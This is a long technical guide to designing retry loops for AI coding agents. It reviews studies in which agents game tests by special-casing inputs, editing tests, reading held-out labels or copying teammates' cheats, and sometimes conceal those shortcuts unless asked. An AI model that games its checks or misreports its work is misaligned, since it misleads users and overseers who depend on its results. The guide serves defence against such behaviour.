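Most builders can't retrain a model, but they decide what it reads and which files it can change. They have to choose the standing instructions, how much access the agent has to the tests, and how each rejection is worded.

### Four prompts for the same impossible task

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the LiveCodeBench problems whose tests require two different results for the same input. In every prompt, they asked for a function that follows the specification and forbade changes to the tests, but they varied the rest of the wording.

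| Prompt | What else the agent should do about the tests |
|---|---|
| A | Pass all of them |
| B | Nothing |
| C | Look for flawed tests, explain any it finds, and put a correct solution ahead of passing them |
| D | Look for flawed tests and, on finding one, stop and explain it without bending the code to fit |

With prompts A and B, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated in more than 85% of runs. The strictest wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3's only to 33%. Performance on the ordinary versions of the problems didn't differ significantly between the prompts.

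Removing "pass all tests" from the prompt wasn't enough, since the models still cheated in most runs with prompt B. Neither prompt A nor prompt B has an instruction for cases where a test contradicts the specification, and the models mostly followed the test. The ban on changing tests doesn't help either, because an agent can special-case an input without changing any test.

On SWE-bench, wording mattered much less. GPT-5 cheated in 66% of runs with a loose prompt similar to B and in 54% with a strict one. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell from 55% to 50%.

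The two strict prompts weren't identical, which may explain part of the difference. The SWE-bench version keeps the order to stop but omits the request to evaluate the tests critically and explain what is wrong with them. It also includes advice that conflicts with that order, such as looking at the failing tests to understand the expected behaviour. An agent that follows this advice will treat a faulty test as part of the specification. The contradiction is probably also harder to notice on SWE-bench, because a bug report may leave much of the correct behaviour unstated, whereas a contest problem comes with a precise description and worked examples. Nobody has tested the effect of each difference separately.

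They also can't explain why o3 cheated so much more than GPT-5 with the same prompt. Training may be the reason. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases how often models exploit a flawed specification, and that rates differ between developers. The same instruction may therefore have to counteract a stronger tendency to cheat in some models than in others.

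Results for Anthropic's models are uneven as well. According to *Reward Hacking*, a prompt against hacking lowered Claude Mythos Preview's hacking rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 45.0% to 37.5%. On impossible tasks in a computer's graphical interface, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. The rise may be due to chance, but an instruction that works for one model and task may not work for another.

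### One added sentence

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested shorter instructions on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The agent had tools, could edit the tests and could submit up to three times. Each condition added one sentence to the same prompt and used the same 60 LiveCodeBench problems, each with one wrong expected value.

| Added sentence | Problems on which Sonnet cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will check the full transcript for cheating | 8 of 60 |
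| A person will review the work afterwards | 6 of 60 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 of 60 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 of 60 |

Sonnet passed 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary problems in every condition, which rules out a large loss of honest performance but not a small one.

The last sentence probably worked best because it named the only shortcut Sonnet used to pass these problems. It might help less in a loop where agents mostly edit tests. The risk of getting caught seems unlikely to explain the result, since the sentence mentions no observer. In another test, Ghosh told Sonnet that its session was recorded but also gave it a second shell, falsely described as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 problems and never used the second shell to write the cheat.

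A warning that appears only after the third rejection would come too late for many of the runs in which agents cheated. Across three Claude models, half of the 55 cheats came by the fourth turn, and 16 came before the agent had run any tests. The number of consecutive failed test runs beforehand predicted cheating no better than chance. Repeated failure therefore doesn't seem to prompt the cheating, at least on short problems where the agent can read the faulty test from the start.

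Asking for a final report also helps. When Ghosh asked the agents what they had changed and why, they disclosed the special case in all 55 instances of cheating. When they weren't asked, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of 52 instances.

### Naming the shortcut

Chen and colleagues tested two warnings against misusing the public labels in AgentPressureBench. Four GPT and Claude agents did one run on each of three tasks, so each prompt had only 12 runs. With the default prompt, the agents exploited the labels in all 12 runs. That fell to nine when the prompt described the labels as held-out test data, to be used for evaluation and not for training or tuning. It fell to one when the prompt explicitly banned using them for "training, tuning, calibration, or direct prediction".

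This is good evidence that the ban works, but it gives only a rough idea of how well. The 95% confidence interval for one run in 12 is about 1.5% to 35%, and the drop from 12 to 9 could easily be due to chance. The ban also replaced a line that told the agent to focus on improving the benchmark score, so removing that line may have contributed to the effect.

Two runs suggest why the exact words matter. With the milder warning, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the labels of a handwriting task, then copied them into its predictions, which, read literally, is neither training nor tuning. Its public score was perfect and its private score was 0.01 out of 1. With the explicit ban, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed copying the answers to a language task, reread the instruction and went back to ordinary improvements. Its private score was 0.97, the same as when it had cheated.

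A list of banned shortcuts will never be complete, so the instructions should also state a general rule, such as that the code must work on inputs the tests don't cover.

### Full, read-only or hidden tests

Restricting access doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access to the tests on SWE-bench. With full access, the agent could read and edit the tests. In the read-only condition, they restored the original tests before scoring, so any edits couldn't affect the score. In the third condition, they hid the tests.

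Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored performance on ordinary tasks and removed the benefit of editing a test. It worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests.

Making tests read-only doesn't stop an agent from writing shortcuts into the solution. It can still return 90 for exactly "1:30", define an object that equals everything, or count how often the test has called the function. In Ghosh's experiment, all 55 cheats were special cases in the solution, so read-only access would have prevented none of them. But in three runs, Sonnet changed a test, ran it and then restored the original, which read-only access could have prevented. A comparison of the final files would miss these edits, and restoring the test file before scoring would be too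 late to prevent them, so the builder has to lock it during the run.

ImpossibleBench may overstate how often agents edit tests to cheat. Khursheed and colleagues found that 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones had broken test files, some of which wouldn't compile. An agent may have to repair such a file before anything can pass. Gabor and colleagues saw far less test editing in their own benchmark, even though ImpossibleBench explicitly forbids it.

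Hiding tests reduces honest performance partly because tests contain information that the task description lacks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares agents that work through a series of requests on one project. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 did 4 to 5 percentage points better when they could see the tests for existing behaviour that had to keep working. The tests for the new request stayed hidden in both conditions. The visible tests protected existing features and revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on. A builder can therefore leave the old tests visible, hide the new ones, and state any required names and formats in the task.

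Hiding every test can be impractical on very long projects. Desai and colleagues note that the instructions might then have to be overly specific, because agents would lack the feedback that engineers normally use. Most SWE-Marathon tasks instead have visible tests that agents can use while they work and stricter hidden checks for the final score.

Even good visible tests produce some false confidence. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen and DeepSeek models small security-sensitive programming tasks, with or without the visible tests in the first prompt. Hidden tests checked function and security. Showing the visible tests raised the success rate on the hidden tests by 19.3 percentage points on average, but lowered it in two of nine combinations of model and benchmark.

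Out of 465 first attempts, the number that passed the visible tests rose from 213 to 389. The number that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones also rose, from 12 to 73. So about a third of the additional visible passes were faulty code, though many of these were probably incomplete solutions rather than deliberate shortcuts.

### When the agent sees only test names

Builders can also hide the test code but report which tests passed. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, tried this with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot agent. The agent had to rebuild a web data table as a reusable library in a different framework, and 222 tests checked a demo page that was supposed to use the library.

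Agents without access to the results built real but unfinished libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. With access, 11 of 12 runs passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those 11, the demo page did some of the library's work, and the matching part of the library was unused or missing. One GPT run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. Ma and colleagues don't call this cheating, because the tests were fair and the agents did produce the tested behaviour. It is still a shortcut, since the user had asked for a library.

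One version of the prompt described the tests as a development aid and not the goal. All three Claude runs with this wording used their libraries properly, compared with one of three under a looser prompt. Of the three GPT-5.5 runs with the same wording, two used the tests and bypassed the library, and the third never ran the tests. Three runs per condition is a very small sample, but the pattern again suggests that models respond differently to the same instruction.

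Ma and colleagues confirmed the problem by replacing part of the library with code that does nothing and rerunning the tests, a check that builders can copy. In one GPT run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed, so the demo couldn't have been using that part. In a Claude run that did use its library, 12 of the 29 failed.

### How much detail a rejection should contain

As with `minutes`, the figures in a test report help the agent write either a real fix or a special case, while a bare "failed" message helps with neither. Leaving out the figures achieves nothing if the agent can open the test file, so the builder should first decide whether to allow that.

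Small hints also add up over several attempts. If an agent learns from each rejection whether its result was too high or too low, it can find any whole number from 1 to 127 within seven attempts, without understanding the problem.

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared types of feedback on 572 pieces of faulty code. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, each got one chance to repair each piece.

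| Feedback | Repaired |
|---|---|
| A bare message that the code is wrong | 53.1% |
| Output of the failing tests | 57.9% |
| Diagnosis by a model that had not seen the correct code | 48.8% |
| Diagnosis by a model that had seen it | 62.9% |
| Test output, code-analysis warnings, the bare message and the informed diagnosis together | 63.6% |

The uninformed diagnosis did worse than no diagnosis. In one example, a function received one argument too many, but the reviewer suggested several unrelated improvements. The model added error handling and left the bug in place. The informed diagnosis identified the exact mistake, so it worked much like a corrective direction. LEAF's robot agents also benefited from learning the hidden cause, and corrections from a stronger model may have helped in RetryRealistic. A loop that already had the correct code wouldn't need an agent, so in practice an informed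 diagnosis has to come from a person or tool that knows something the agent doesn't.

The advantage of test output over a bare message grew over repeated rounds. On tasks drawn from larger projects, it rose from about 5 percentage points after one round to about 9 after three, averaged over the five models. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated the single-round comparison with two of the models. It again found an advantage in Python, this time of 3 to 4 points, but no significant difference in a small extension to Java.

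None of these figures separates real fixes from shortcuts. FeedbackEval used the same tests to supply feedback and to judge repairs, so a special case written for the tested inputs would count as a successful repair.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) used separate hidden tests to check patches from a loop. The loop revised a patch until it passed a test that a model had written from the bug report. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could see that test and other debugging information, 22 revised patches passed it, but only 8 of them also passed the hidden tests. When the loop told it only whether the test had passed, 14 revised patches passed, and 6 of them also passed the hidden tests. Withholding detail led to fewer patches that passed the model-written test but failed the hidden ones (8 instead of 14), but also slightly fewer real fixes (6 instead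 of 8). With GPT-4o, withholding detail removed more real fixes than false passes.

Many of the false passes may have been honest mistakes. For example, one bug report was about a web page that displayed stored data with the wrong quotation marks. The revised patch handled the report's example correctly but showed a blank placeholder for data it couldn't convert. To pass the hidden test, it had to display that data unchanged.

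The format of the detail seems to matter less. Liang and colleagues compared returning the raw logs of all failures with returning a short summary of at most two, starting from the same 465 first attempts. Each format did better on six, and the other 453 tied. In 213 of those ties, though, the first attempt had passed the visible tests, so no feedback was sent in either format.

There is even less evidence on tone. In AgentPressureBench, the insistent messages that led to earlier exploitation also demanded larger improvements, so tone and demand changed together. Exploitation came at round 12 on average with the most hostile version, which included insults, and at round 4 with the insistent one. Reassuring prompts made Gemma sound calmer, but nobody has shown that they reduce shortcuts.

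No published experiment appears to isolate how the detail or tone of a rejection message affects special-casing in a coding loop. Researchers could test this by copying a failed run and sending each copy a different message.

### One rejection, rewritten three times

Suppose that the second attempt at `minutes` has failed, that the agent can't open the test file, and that the loop returns this message:

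> Still not good enough! Two tests fail. All six must pass next time.

The following versions are untested as a set, but the evidence supports most of the changes. The first replaces the demand with facts:

> Two of six tests fail. `minutes("1:30")` returned 1.5, but the expected result is 90. `minutes("0:20")` returned 0.33, but the expected result is 20.

The revised feedback omits the complaint because it contained no information and might push the agent towards a shortcut. The numbers make the bug much easier to find, but they also give the agent everything it needs to write two special cases.

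> Durations with one colon come out wrong. For example, `minutes("1:30")` returned 1.5, but the expected result is 90. Fix the rule for every duration of this form. Do not special-case test inputs.

This second version describes the kind of input that fails and gives one example. Its last sentence names the likely shortcut, as in Ghosh's most effective condition. The test for "0:20" now works like a held-out test, because an agent that hard-codes 90 for "1:30" will still fail it. The builder should also keep a few more test inputs, such as "2:45", that never appear in a rejection.

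> Durations with one colon come out wrong. For example, `minutes("1:30")` returned 1.5, but the expected result is 90. The user confirms that the first number always means hours. State which assumption in your code was wrong, then change it. Do not special-case test inputs. If an expected result contradicts the request, explain the contradiction and stop.

The third version adds the cause, which the loop should include only if it comes from someone who knows the format, because a guess could do more harm than a bare "failed". Asking the agent which assumption was wrong makes it harder for it to resubmit the right-to-left rule with new variable names. The final sentence comes from Zhong and colleagues' strictest prompt. It belongs in the standing instructions too, since many agents cheat before their first rejection. The loop must then accept the explanation as a valid way to end the run.

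## Choosing what the next attempt sees

The rejection message makes up only a few lines of what the model reads before its next attempt. The rest is whatever the loop has kept from the run so far, and the builder can choose that as well as the message's wording. Suppose again that the second attempt at `minutes` has failed. There are four main policies for what to show the model before the third.

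| Policy | What the model reads next | Bad pattern it may carry over | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | The request, both functions and both test reports | The right-to-left rule, which the model may edit instead of replacing | A prompt that grows with every attempt |
| Summary of lessons | The request and a short note on what went wrong | A wrong diagnosis, or a note that omits one of the user's rules | An extra model call for each note |
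| Fresh start | The request alone | Nothing in the text, though changed files may remain | Finding out again what the failures revealed |
| Several candidates | Usually the full history, from which the model proposes several actions and a selector picks one | Any mistake that all the candidates share | Several times as many tokens |

### Keeping the full history

Most loops keep the full history by default. At `minutes`, this preserves the 1.5 and the 90 that expose the bug, but the model has to read everything again on each attempt. Suppose the first prompt has 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and each round adds 4,000. Over n attempts, the model reads

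5,000n + 4,000 × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

tokens. Ten attempts take 230,000, compared with 50,000 for ten fresh starts. Reusing earlier computation lowers the price, but a long context can also make the work worse. According to *Slipstream* (2026), models become less accurate as their context grows, even when it still contains everything they need.

The content of a failed attempt can harm the next attempt more than the length it adds to the prompt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared small coding models that saw their failed program with the same models starting again from the problem alone. Showing them the program raised the share of near-identical retries from 2–14% to 33–68%, and they solved fewer problems. The harm was smaller for the largest model, probably because its failed programs were better starting points.

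Showing a model the error message doesn't necessarily stop it from making nearly the same attempt again. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a Qwen model wrote mathematical proofs for a program to check. When the model saw its previous proof, 83.9% of its new attempts were at least 90% similar to the last one, and adding the error message lowered this only to 81.7%. The message helped the model find more correct proofs, but on several problems it still did worse than when it started from scratch each time. The comparison covers only 11 problems.

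On larger tasks, the history of a failed attempt can help the agent get further in the next one. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) retried 85 failed repairs of real Python bugs. The share of retries in which the agent changed a Python file was 14 percentage points higher with the full transcript. But once the agent had edited a file that needed fixing, it passed about as often with the transcript as without it (59.7% versus 56.1%).

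Agents also copy good habits. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents a written example of an earlier task in which an agent changed stored data. When the example included a check of that data, 84% of agents made the same check in their own task, compared with 17% when it didn't. Builders who trim a history should therefore avoid cutting the checks, which can look like clutter.

### Written lessons since Reflexion

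The written lesson goes back to *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), in which one model attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model writes a short lesson explaining what went wrong. The task is then reset, and the first model tries again, usually with the last one to three lessons in its prompt. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, it solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. In a test on factual questions, giving the model a written lesson along with its last attempt raised accuracy by 8 percentage points over giving it the last attempt alone.

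Later results are more mixed. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Reflexion with the small model Qwen3-8B on five sets of tool-use tasks. The model's scores rose on four, in one case from 26.2 to 34.5, but fell from 11.4 to 6.8 on VitaBench, where its initial score was lowest. In the Python study, showing the model a lesson worked no better than showing it the full transcript. *Memory Tax* (2026) found that on web tasks, lessons from earlier tasks could work better than showing the most similar past runs, but several lesson-writing methods did worse on tool use. The effect also depends on the model, so *REM* (2026) recommends a short trial without memory before adding it.

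The main weakness of having an agent write its own lessons is that the model that failed also has to diagnose the failure. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined the logs of a Reflexion agent on ALFWorld. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed at least one lesson, the agent kept writing nearly the same lesson, and none of its 121 lessons for those tasks named the object it was supposed to handle. One task was to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 lessons for it were about a tomato and a microwave.

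When Dixit and colleagues wiped the memory before each attempt, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on its first try. It had previously needed seven tries for one and eight for the other. It still failed the other 14 tasks, so bad lessons were far from its only problem. The researchers then used a program to extract the failed actions and the responses to them from the log, and the model wrote its lesson from these. The share of lessons that named the right object rose to 86%, partly because the prompt also restated the task. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks. It ran on GPT-3.5. The newer GPT-4o mini named the right object in every lesson without this help, but it solved only two tasks.

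A stricter format may also help. For a maze task, the prompt in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) asks for at most five sentences on what strategy the agent actually followed and why it failed, with concrete coordinates.

An accepted answer can produce a bad lesson too. In *Hippo* (2026), one task was to find which of a user's code repositories had more than 100 stars, and the correct answer was "N/A" because none did. The stored lesson was to answer "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. The agent applied it to three related tasks where some repositories did pass, and failed all eight attempts at each. A later version stored the procedure instead (sort the repositories by stars and check the counts), and every attempt succeeded.

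Lessons can also lead an agent to a shortcut. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) describes tests in which models could complete a task only by editing a checklist to show work they hadn't done. After each low score, the model reflected on how to improve, then tried again with its earlier attempts and reflections in its context. GPT-4o mini took the shortcut in 2% of these runs, but never in 10,000 single attempts. Extra tries alone can't explain the difference, because a shortcut rare enough never to appear in 10,000 attempts would very likely appear in at most 0.3% of runs of ten tries. For the other three models, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97%.

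This is fairly direct evidence that a model's own record of low scores can lead it to take a shortcut. But the models are old, the task couldn't be passed honestly, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of the record from the effect of asking the model to reflect.

A lesson given after a failure may help partly for reasons unrelated to that failure. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) reports that, for agents writing programs to control a robot, plain retries solved 73.1% of scenes, retries with guidance compiled after a failure solved 92.9%, and retries with a fixed template solved 95.6%. In a related test, agents succeeded on their first attempt 37% of the time when given the retry prompt, compared with 19% when given the ordinary prompt. A builder who sees the same lesson after many failures should probably move it into the standing instructions.

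### What summaries leave out

Loops also summarise long conversations, and Anthropic's warning that this can lose instructions seems justified. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries of real user sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Benchmark scores barely changed because agents can reread most of what they need from files, but a user's order not to touch the test file may exist only in the conversation. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack that biases a summary so that it omits a legitimate rule.

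The loop in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt word for word, so the rules in it survive. It also keeps the last action with its result, and adds a summary of progress, constraints and next steps. Rules that the user adds later may still be lost from the summary. A builder could protect them by copying them into a separate list that the model never rewrites.

### Debugging decay and fresh starts

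Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tried to work out when a loop should abandon its history. They gave 18 models up to five rounds of debugging on HumanEval and fitted the effectiveness of each round to

E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt).

E₀ is the share of problems solved on the first attempt, t is the number of debugging attempts, and λ measures how fast those attempts lose value. Effectiveness falls by θ percent after

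t = ln(100 ÷ (100 − θ)) ÷ λ

attempts. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, λ is 0.97, so effectiveness falls by half after 0.7 attempts and by 80% after 1.7, which Adnan and Kuhn round up to one and two. Most models lost 60–80% within two or three attempts.

As with shortcut hazards, selection explains some of this decline, because easy problems drop out first. Suppose a model has an 80% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a set and a 10% chance for each in the other half. It solves 45% of the problems on its first attempt, 23% of the rest on its second and 13% of what remains on its third. Its success rate falls by about 70% between the first and third attempts with no change in its ability.

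The fresh starts are better evidence, because they would make no difference if difficulty explained the whole decline. Adnan and Kuhn cleared the conversation once effectiveness fell by 50% or by 80%, and kept the total number of attempts at six. With the earlier restart, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 went from 84.1% to 92.1% and Llama 3.1 8B from 72.6% to 82.3%. Seven of nine models did better with the earlier restart than without a restart, and all nine did better with the later one, though some differences amount to a single problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem within two attempts, so the results may not apply to newer models on harder work.

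Fresh starts seem less effective on longer tasks. LEAF's robot agents recovered less often when they started fresh than when they kept their history. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a fresh context changed how attempts failed but had little effect on how often they failed. None of the 20 attempts with a fresh context succeeded, and one of the 20 without it did.

A new conversation also doesn't undo changes to files. In *SWE-Residual* (2026), three agents that inherited earlier work failed 62% to 81% of the tasks they had solved from a clean start. Some of those failures would have happened anyway, because agents don't always solve the same task twice, but the rates are high enough to justify resetting the files.

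It is also hard to tell which attempts to restart. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) found that early signs in a run were barely better than chance at separating good and bad attempts at the same task. These results suggest starting fresh when attempts are short and the rejections have revealed little. If a failed attempt revealed something that took a lot of work to learn, the builder should include it in the next attempt.

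### Choosing among several candidates

The fourth policy uses more computation before the agent acts. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose four or eight actions at every turn and a second model pick one. The loop executes only that action, so the other candidates never enter the history and can't change any files.

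In one run, a command to start a compiler had just failed with "not found", although the file existed. Five of the eight candidates tried the command again. The selector chose one that checked the file's permissions and asked for its version. This also failed, but it showed that the file was executable, and the agent soon found another way to run the compiler.

On 89 command-line tasks, having a stronger model select from four candidates raised K2-Horizon's pass rate from 73.3% to 77.9% and Qwen3.6's from 47.5% to 52.8%. With eight candidates, Qwen3.6 rose further to 55.2%, but K2-Horizon reached only 76.7%. On 36 hard tasks, a judge found that 24% of K2-Horizon's ordinary runs and 42% of Qwen3.6's repeated a failed action at least three times. Selection lowered both figures by 14 to 18 percentage points. Runs with selection took 40–50% fewer turns but used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens.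 The selectors pass more than 80% of these tasks themselves, so a builder should first check whether the selector would do better working alone.

A selector that looks for progress might favour shortcuts. Bhandari and colleagues had a judge examine all 2,300 passing runs, and it flagged 17 as reward hacking. Four were among the 430 ordinary runs (0.9%) and 13 among the 1,870 with selection (0.7%), so selection didn't noticeably increase the rate. But in one run, the selector picked a series of actions that looked for the benchmark's public code, downloaded it and read the reference solution. All the tasks have honest solutions, so the count doesn't show what a selector would do when every honest action leads to another rejection.

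Adding candidates can make the choice less reliable. In tests on robots, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that choosing from more candidates increasingly favoured those whose scores were too high. Picking at random, with better odds for higher-scoring candidates, helped only modestly.

### A shortcut in a shared record

An agent that sees past attempts can pick up a shortcut from them as easily as an honest mistake. Vaid measured how often this happens in teams of agents. In the main experiment, agents could open a file with their teammates' code from the previous round. Each entry was labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. None of the tasks could be solved honestly, so only a cheat could be accepted.

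Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, 33% cheated with an empty file, but their instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. That sentence seems to explain much of their cheating. Of 68 agents working alone with the sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions left it out.

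Vaid then showed agents identical cheating code and changed only the text around it.

| Change to a record with an accepted cheat | Cheated without the change | Cheated with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the labels | 96% | 88% |
| Remove the sentence about acceptance | 96% | 81% |
| Add that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Add that the test is faulty (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 44% |
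| Add that the record is for information only (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 80% |

Agents seem to treat the label as permission, but the code itself also shows them a method that works. That would explain why so many still copied the cheat after an audit reversed its acceptance. When an AI reviewer assigned the labels, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw these labeled cheats also cheated. The lower rate may mean agents no longer expected passing the tests to be enough, but the experiment didn't isolate this.

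The models differed greatly. A single accepted cheat in the file raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. GPT-5.6 Luna already cheated in 44% of cases without one and reached 96% with it, while GPT-5.6 Terra went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. About four fifths of Vaid's 20,111 agents ran on Luna, so the headline rates mostly reflect that model's behavior.

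Seeing a teammate's rejected work also differs from having one's own work rejected. Vaid compared the two sources only for accepted cheats. All 84 agents copied the cheat when it appeared as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 did when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. No published experiment appears to test the most important case in an ordinary loop, where the checker has rejected the agent's own shortcut and the code stays in the agent's history.

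The evidence for a fresh start is stronger after an accepted shortcut. Cheating carried over to the next problem (70% versus 32%) within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% versus 32%, which could be chance.

### Which facts to keep

Nobody has tested a complete set of rules for what to carry into a retry. The following choices combine measured effects with inference.

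| Part of the failed attempt | What to do with it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request and rules | Keep them word for word | Measured loss of rules in summaries; the remedy is inference |
| Failed inputs, with expected and actual results | Copy them from the log | Small measured benefit from extracted facts |
| The agent's explanation | Keep it only if the log supports it | Measured errors, mostly in old models |
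| Checks the agent performed | Keep them | Agents copied checks in one experiment; their value in retries is inference |
| The failed code | Remove it if retries barely change | Measured in small models; inference for larger ones |
| The label "accepted" | Add it only after hidden tests pass | Vaid's suggestion, based on the label experiments |
| A rejected shortcut | Remove the code and keep a general ban | Inference |

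The last row is the least certain, and Vaid leaves it to future research. Removing the code should help, because many agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. But the agent might then find the same shortcut again without knowing that the checker had refused it. A general ban reduces that risk, and Ghosh's sentence against special-casing worked well without an example to copy. The complete record should remain in a log that the agent can't read, so that the user can still see evidence of the shortcut.

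For `minutes`, the third attempt could start from the original request and this note:

> The user allows changes only to `minutes.py`. "45m", "2h", "1h30m" and "1:30:00" passed. `minutes("1:30")` returned 1.5, but the expected result is 90. Treating the last number as seconds caused this error. Do not special-case test inputs.

The note leaves out both failed functions but keeps the evidence against the right-to-left rule, which a fresh start without the note would lose. The loop must also restore `minutes.py` to its original state, or the agent will find the old rule as soon as it opens the file.

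## Setting a retry limit and giving the agent a way out

The note for a third attempt at `minutes` is useful only if a third attempt is worth making. That depends first on the kind of failure, because some failures go away on a second try and others never will.

### Which failures to retry

| Failure | Next move | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It may pass by itself | Wait, then repeat the same action | A busy server refuses a request |
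| It will persist until something changes | Change the approach, or ask for what is missing | The agent can't write to the folder with the code |
| The task contradicts itself | Stop and explain | The tests for `minutes` require "2h" to give both 120 and 121 |

An ordinary failed test belongs in the second row, since the same code will fail again. Retrying won't fix a permission error either, but it can clear a temporary fault. If each retry has a 50% chance of clearing the fault, three retries will clear about 88% of such faults.

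The first error often doesn't show whether a failure is temporary or permanent. In the experiments in *Knowing When to Stop*, a temporary loss of the agent's workspace produced two connection errors and then cleared, while a permanent loss produced the same error every time, so the researchers counted a loss as permanent only after three failures in a row. They caution that this number suits their experiment and isn't a general limit.

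*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the design decisions behind a working agent loop. A web service can return the same status code for an overload, a short rate limit or a used-up quota. An overload calls for a wait of seconds and a short rate limit for about a minute, but a used-up quota blocks requests until the provider resets it. Joshi's loop never retries a failed login or a malformed request.

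A timeout is riskier when the action changes something, because the action may have succeeded. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) consider a retry justified only if there is proof that the first request didn't run, or if the service guarantees that it will treat repeated requests with the same key as one. Many agents retry without checking. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, when a payment or similar action returned an error, Claude Sonnet 5 mishandled it in 77.5% of runs, Opus 5 in 27.3% and Fable 5.1 in 11.8%. In about a third of the mishandled cases, the action took effect twice. In nearly all the others, the agent repeated the action without checking, but the repeat happened to change nothing.

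Agents can also give up when a fault is temporary. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) compares two messages for a rate limit. When the message was "Wait before retrying.", five OpenAI models recovered in 6% of trials on average, and most trials ended with no repair at all. When the message specified which call to repeat after a few seconds, they recovered in 88%. A loop that automatically waits and retries calls that are safe to repeat avoids this problem.

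Builders should also add up the retries at every level of the program. In Joshi's loop, the code that sends requests tries three times in each of six rounds, so a single failure can produce 18 requests. A limit on the total time and number of tries prevents this. The loop should count automatic retries separately from attempts at the task.

### What one more attempt must be worth

When a new approach might work, the builder has to weigh the chance of a real solution against the risk of a shortcut. It helps to measure both in solved tasks. Among runs that reach attempt k, let pₖ be the chance that the attempt produces a real solution and hₖ the chance that it produces a shortcut. Let w be the harm from an accepted shortcut, so w = 3 means one shortcut cancels the value of three solved tasks. Let d be the chance that a monitor or hidden test catches a shortcut before anyone relies on it, and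 let c be the running cost of an attempt.

Attempt k then has an expected gain of pₖ. Its expected harm is hₖ(1 − d)w, since only undetected shortcuts do damage. The loop should allow the attempt only if

pₖ > hₖ(1 − d)w + c.

In an invented example, w is 3 and c is 0.01, so a hundred attempts cost as much as one solved task is worth. The last two columns give the right-hand side of the rule, the value that the chance of a solution has to exceed.

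| Attempt | Chance of a real solution | Hazard | Minimum without detection | Minimum with d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.070 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.130 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.190 | 0.082 |

If nothing detects shortcuts, the loop should stop after two attempts, because a third has a 0.08 chance of success and is only worth making if that chance is above 0.13. If a monitor catches 60% of shortcuts, the threshold falls to 0.058, so the third attempt is worth making. A fourth isn't worth making in either case.

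If no run stops early, about 38 of every 100 reach the third attempt, which adds 3.1 solutions and 1.5 shortcuts. Without detection, the harm from those shortcuts cancels out the benefit of 4.6 solved tasks. With detection, the harm falls to the equivalent of 1.8 solved tasks and running costs add 0.4, so the third attempt is worth making by a small margin.

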